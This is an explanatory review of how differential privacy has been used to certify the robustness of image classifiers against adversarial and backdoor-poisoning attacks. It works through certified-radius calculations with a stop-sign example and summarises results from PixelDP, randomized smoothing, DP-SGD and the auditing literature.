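This conversion allows a comparison of the guarantees on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.1 in PixelDP's units. PixelDP certified about 60% of pictures. For the noisy classifier with σ = 0.5, the total variation bound limits the loss of accuracy to 16 percentage points, which guarantees an accuracy of about 67%. The 60% counts pictures whose correct label an attacker cannot change, while the 67% is an average chance of getting the right label from a single draw, so the higher figure doesn't mean the noisy classifier is safer.

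## Testing the three uses the note proposed

Pinot and colleagues end the 2019 note by sorting practical problems into three settings. For systems that need both differential privacy and robustness, such as image or voice classifiers, they suggest treating the two problems "simultaneously, with the same tools". Designers of systems that need only robustness can borrow noise methods from the privacy literature. Where only privacy matters, Pinot and colleagues think frameworks for testing robustness could also test privacy "with minor adaptations". They were already working on the robustness-only setting and hoped others would investigate the other two.

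### Robustness alone

The note's three examples of defences that use privacy noise are the group's own companion paper, PixelDP and the method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. All three are older than the note, so the note described a transfer that was already under way. Cohen and colleagues explain in a footnote that they dropped the name PixelDP because their improved analysis does not involve differential privacy.

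Researchers in this field had also used the Rényi divergence before the note. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2018) used it to improve on PixelDP's certificates. The note does not cite this paper.

To compare these methods, suppose that a classifier with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 on the picture labels a stop sign "stop" with probability 0.9 and "yield" with probability 0.1. The smoothed classifier therefore answers "stop". The certified radius depends on which proof one uses:

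| What the proof uses | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| One pair of values (ε, δ), as in PixelDP, with δ = 0.05 | 0.194 |
| Rényi divergence at the best order | 0.516 |
| Total variation distance, as in the French group's 2021 paper | 0.524 |
| The worst possible classifier | 0.641 |

Every row uses the same classifier and noise. In the first row, PixelDP's margin condition holds for ε up to 0.984, which gives a radius of 0.194 under its formula for Gaussian noise. Choosing the best δ for this picture raises the radius only to 0.195.

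For the second row, Li and colleagues calculated how far apart two distributions must be if they have different most likely labels. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities on the clean picture, the Rényi divergence of order λ must be at least

−log( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 × [ (p₁^(1−λ) + p₂^(1−λ))/2 ]^(1/(1−λ)) )

By the Gaussian formula, an attack of size α produces a divergence of at most λα²/(2σ²). If this is below the minimum at any order, the attack cannot change the label. In the example, the best order is about 1.45. The minimum there is 0.772, which gives α = 0.516. (The appendix in which Cohen and colleagues restate this formula misprints the outer exponent as 1 − λ.)

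Cohen and colleagues instead considered every classifier that would give "stop" a probability of 0.9 on the noisy picture, and asked which one an attacker could damage most. It is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the direction of the attack. An attack of size α lowers its probability of "stop" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − α/σ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This reaches one half when α = 1.28σ, or 0.641. In general, the certified radius is

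σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the linear classifier has the same probabilities and fails just beyond this distance. A particular neural network may still be robust at larger distances.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of photographs at a distance of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered photographs. At a distance of 2, they certified 19%. PixelDP had certified 40% at a distance of 0.2. The two teams used different networks, so the better proof may not explain the whole improvement.

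### Recovering the exact radius from privacy

Five years later, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), including Mathias Lécuyer, who had worked on PixelDP, returned to differential privacy. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, they derived the exact radius from f-differential privacy, which limits how well anyone can guess the input from the output.

Suppose an observer sees the output and must decide whether the input was x or x'. A false alarm is answering x' when the input was x, and a miss is answering x when it was x'. If the false alarm rate is a, the miss rate is at least f(a). For Gaussian noise and two pictures at distance α, f(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − α/σ).

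The observer can use the label to decide. In the stop sign example, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let the observer answer x' whenever the label is not "stop". The false alarm rate is 0.1.
2. The observer then misses x' whenever it gets the label "stop". The probability of "stop" on x' is therefore at least f(0.1).
3. Now let the observer answer x' only when the label is "yield". The false alarm rate is again 0.1, so the miss rate is at least f(0.1), and the probability of "yield" on x' is at most 1 − f(0.1).
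4. "Stop" stays ahead if f(0.1) is greater than 1 − f(0.1), which means that f(0.1) must exceed one half. This holds for α below 0.641.

PixelDP's smaller radius therefore came from the way it measured privacy. Part of the loss comes from its formula for Gaussian noise, which requires more noise than is necessary for the guarantee. With the least noise that gives ε = 0.984 and δ = 0.05, the same margin condition would certify a radius of about 0.37. The rest of the loss comes from describing the noise by a single pair (ε, δ) instead of the whole function f.

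Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this only proves a known result again. The practical benefit comes from composition, the privacy rules for combining several noisy computations on the same input. Two steps with Gaussian noise σ₁ and σ₂ have the same guarantee as one step with noise σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². For example, processing a picture twice with noise of 0.71 gives the same guarantee as processing it once with noise of 0.5. The guarantee stays the same even if the second step depends on the result of the first.

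They used this against attackers who can change every pixel by a small amount. The first step adds noise to the picture, and a network uses the result to pick out the parts that matter for the label. The second step fades out the rest of the original picture and adds fresh noise. It needs less noise because the attacker has fewer useful pixels to change. A classifier then combines both noisy versions.

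Accuracy improved by up to 15 percentage points on a CIFAR-10 benchmark that the team designed to reward this kind of adaptation, but certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by at most 1.6 points. The noise reduction does not apply to Euclidean attacks, because the attacker can concentrate the whole change on the parts the network keeps.

### Diffusion models and noise chosen for each picture

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, applied composition to Euclidean attacks. Their method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. Each step includes a nudge towards the original picture, which counts as a private computation on that picture. A privacy filter tracks the total privacy loss and stops the nudges once it reaches the permitted limit. A classifier then labels the finished picture.

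They tested 250 ImageNet photographs. With σ = 1.5, certified accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 45.6% for DensePure, an earlier method that also removes noise in several steps, a difference of three photographs. With σ = 1, a simpler method that removes the noise in a single step did better, at 62.0% against 60.4%. These figures are for distance zero, so they give the share of photographs that a method labels correctly with high confidence and do not measure protection against an attack.

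Other recent gains did not come from privacy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level for each picture and a second to label the picture using that noise. The guarantee holds only if an attacker can change neither the noise level nor the label, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On ImageNet, Sun, Mao and Vechev report certified accuracy gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their proof relies on a limit to how fast the label probabilities can change as the picture changes.

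In *Position*, a critique of certified defences, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) judge that worst-case analyses like Cohen's have performed better than those based on differential privacy or the Rényi divergence. They also warn that a picture someone has altered before it reaches the classifier can receive a certificate for its wrong label. Privacy theory supplied the first certificate for a single addition of noise, but not the best one. It later provided a way to certify several steps that depend on one another.

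### When a system needs both

The note's equivalence does guarantee both privacy and robustness for the picture that a classifier labels. However, the noise hides only differences of up to α, so it may not hide that the picture shows a stop sign.

Privacy in machine learning usually means protecting the training data. Lecuyer and colleagues call their use of differential privacy "completely different and orthogonal" to that purpose. Protecting the training data requires treating the training algorithm as the probabilistic mapping, with the training set as its input and the trained network as its output.

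The usual method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. A network learns in many small steps, each following a gradient, the direction that most reduces its error on a few training examples. DP-SGD shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit C, then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients.

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested whether this also makes a network robust. They trained the same small network on MNIST digits with and without DP-SGD. The private version had an ε below 5 with δ = 0.000001. They then attacked both networks with projected gradient descent, which improves an adversarial example over many steps (40 in these results):

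| Largest change to each pixel | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, private training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Private training lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points on unaltered digits but by almost twenty under the weakest attack. Both networks failed under the stronger attacks, so there was little room for a difference between them. The team also estimated the average Euclidean distance from a digit to the nearest point where the label changes. It fell from 1.97 to 1.65 with private training.

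On CIFAR-10, the private network was already 11 points less accurate without an attack, so the team compared only the shapes of the two networks' decision boundaries. The average distance to the boundary was again about 11% smaller with private training.

This evidence is limited and comes mostly from one small network on an easy dataset. Tursynbek and colleagues also found an exception: when they raised C well above its usual value, which also increased the noise, the private network became more robust to strong one-step attacks. Their results show that privacy for the training data is not a substitute for robustness. They do not contradict the note's claim, because DP-SGD limits the effect of changing a training record, while the attacker changes an input picture.

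Adding adversarial training, a standard defence, to private training creates another problem, because its attack examples are made from the private training pictures and can reveal more about them. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, therefore make these examples from pictures that already contain privacy noise. They also add noise to the picture and to a hidden layer, and combine the two into a certificate like PixelDP's. The privacy and robustness guarantees both use privacy noise and composition, as the note suggested, but the team had to prove each one separately.

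Atif's laboratory, LAMSADE, later treated combining robustness and privacy as an open problem. Its *Algorithms for Simultaneous Guarantee of Robustness and Privacy in Machine Learning* is an undated proposal for a six-month internship, with Atif as one of three supervisors. The supervisors wanted the intern to develop algorithms that guarantee both properties, and to work out when the two conflict and when they help each other. The proposal cites Tursynbek's paper as evidence of a conflict, so it dates from 2020 or later. Its five references do not include the 2019 note.

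### Treating the training set and the picture as one input

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with both the training data and the picture. An attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a certain sticker to the training set, label them "yield", and later put the same sticker on a real sign. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) offers a certificate against such attacks by treating the training set and the picture as a single input. The probabilistic mapping then covers training a network with some randomness, adding noise to the picture and producing a label.

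The method describes each random step by its privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. Existing privacy software can combine the profiles of very different steps, such as DP-SGD training and Gaussian noise on a picture. If δ(ε) is the combined profile, the attacker cannot change the most likely label as long as

max e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

where each maximum is over all values of ε. The first term is a lower limit on the leading label's probability after the attack. The second is a lower limit on the probability of getting any label except the runner-up. This is PixelDP's argument again, but with the best pair (ε, δ) for each term.

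The simplest example divides the training set into N parts, trains a network on each part and picks one at random. An attacker who changes R training examples can affect at most R of the networks, so the chosen network is affected with probability at most R/N. If δ(ε) is now the profile of the noise on the picture alone, the combined profile is R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ(ε).

Suppose N = 100, σ = 0.5, and the whole process gives the stop sign the same probabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.1. If the attacker can also change ten training examples, the certified radius for the picture falls from 0.64 to about 0.54.

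With DP-SGD, the training noise that protects the label also limits what the network reveals about any one training record. This is the closest match to what the note proposed for systems that need both guarantees. However, estimating the label probabilities requires training many networks. Each network reveals a little more about the same records, so the privacy guarantee is weaker for the whole collection than for a single network.

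Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe the attacker in more detail. They set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can change, how much each example's image can change, how much its label can change, and how much the image can change at prediction time. Their method works with several measures of the distance between distributions. They value the Rényi divergence because it is easy to add up over many noisy steps, but they get the tightest certificates from the measure that underlies privacy profiles.

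### Using attacks to test privacy

The note's suggestion for systems that need only privacy is the least developed of the three. Pinot and colleagues do not name a testing framework or describe the adaptations it would need.

To disprove a privacy claim, an auditor has to find two neighbouring inputs whose output probabilities differ more than the claim allows. If the input is a picture, an adversarial attack can find such a pair directly. Suppose an attack of size α lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.9 to 0.3. The probability of some other label rises from 0.1 to 0.7, a factor of seven, so the classical condition fails for any ε below log 7, or about 1.95. The auditor would still have to change the attack's goal, because ordinary attacks are designed to cause a wrong label, and the largest probability ratio may belong to a rare label. A failed attack would not prove the privacy claim,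 since a better attack might succeed.

This approach suits private training less well, because the neighbouring inputs are then two training sets, and an adversarial attack on a finished network changes neither. Membership inference does test the effect of changing the training set, because the attacker guesses whether a particular record was in it. If an attacker recognises half of the records in the set and wrongly picks out 1% of those outside it, e^ε must be at least 50, so the classical guarantee cannot hold with ε below about 3.9.

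A model with a good robustness score can even have worse privacy. Tursynbek and colleagues cite Song, Shokri and Mittal, who found that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to membership inference. They also cite Hayes, who proved that adversarial training can increase or decrease this vulnerability, depending on the size of the attacks used in training and the number of training examples.
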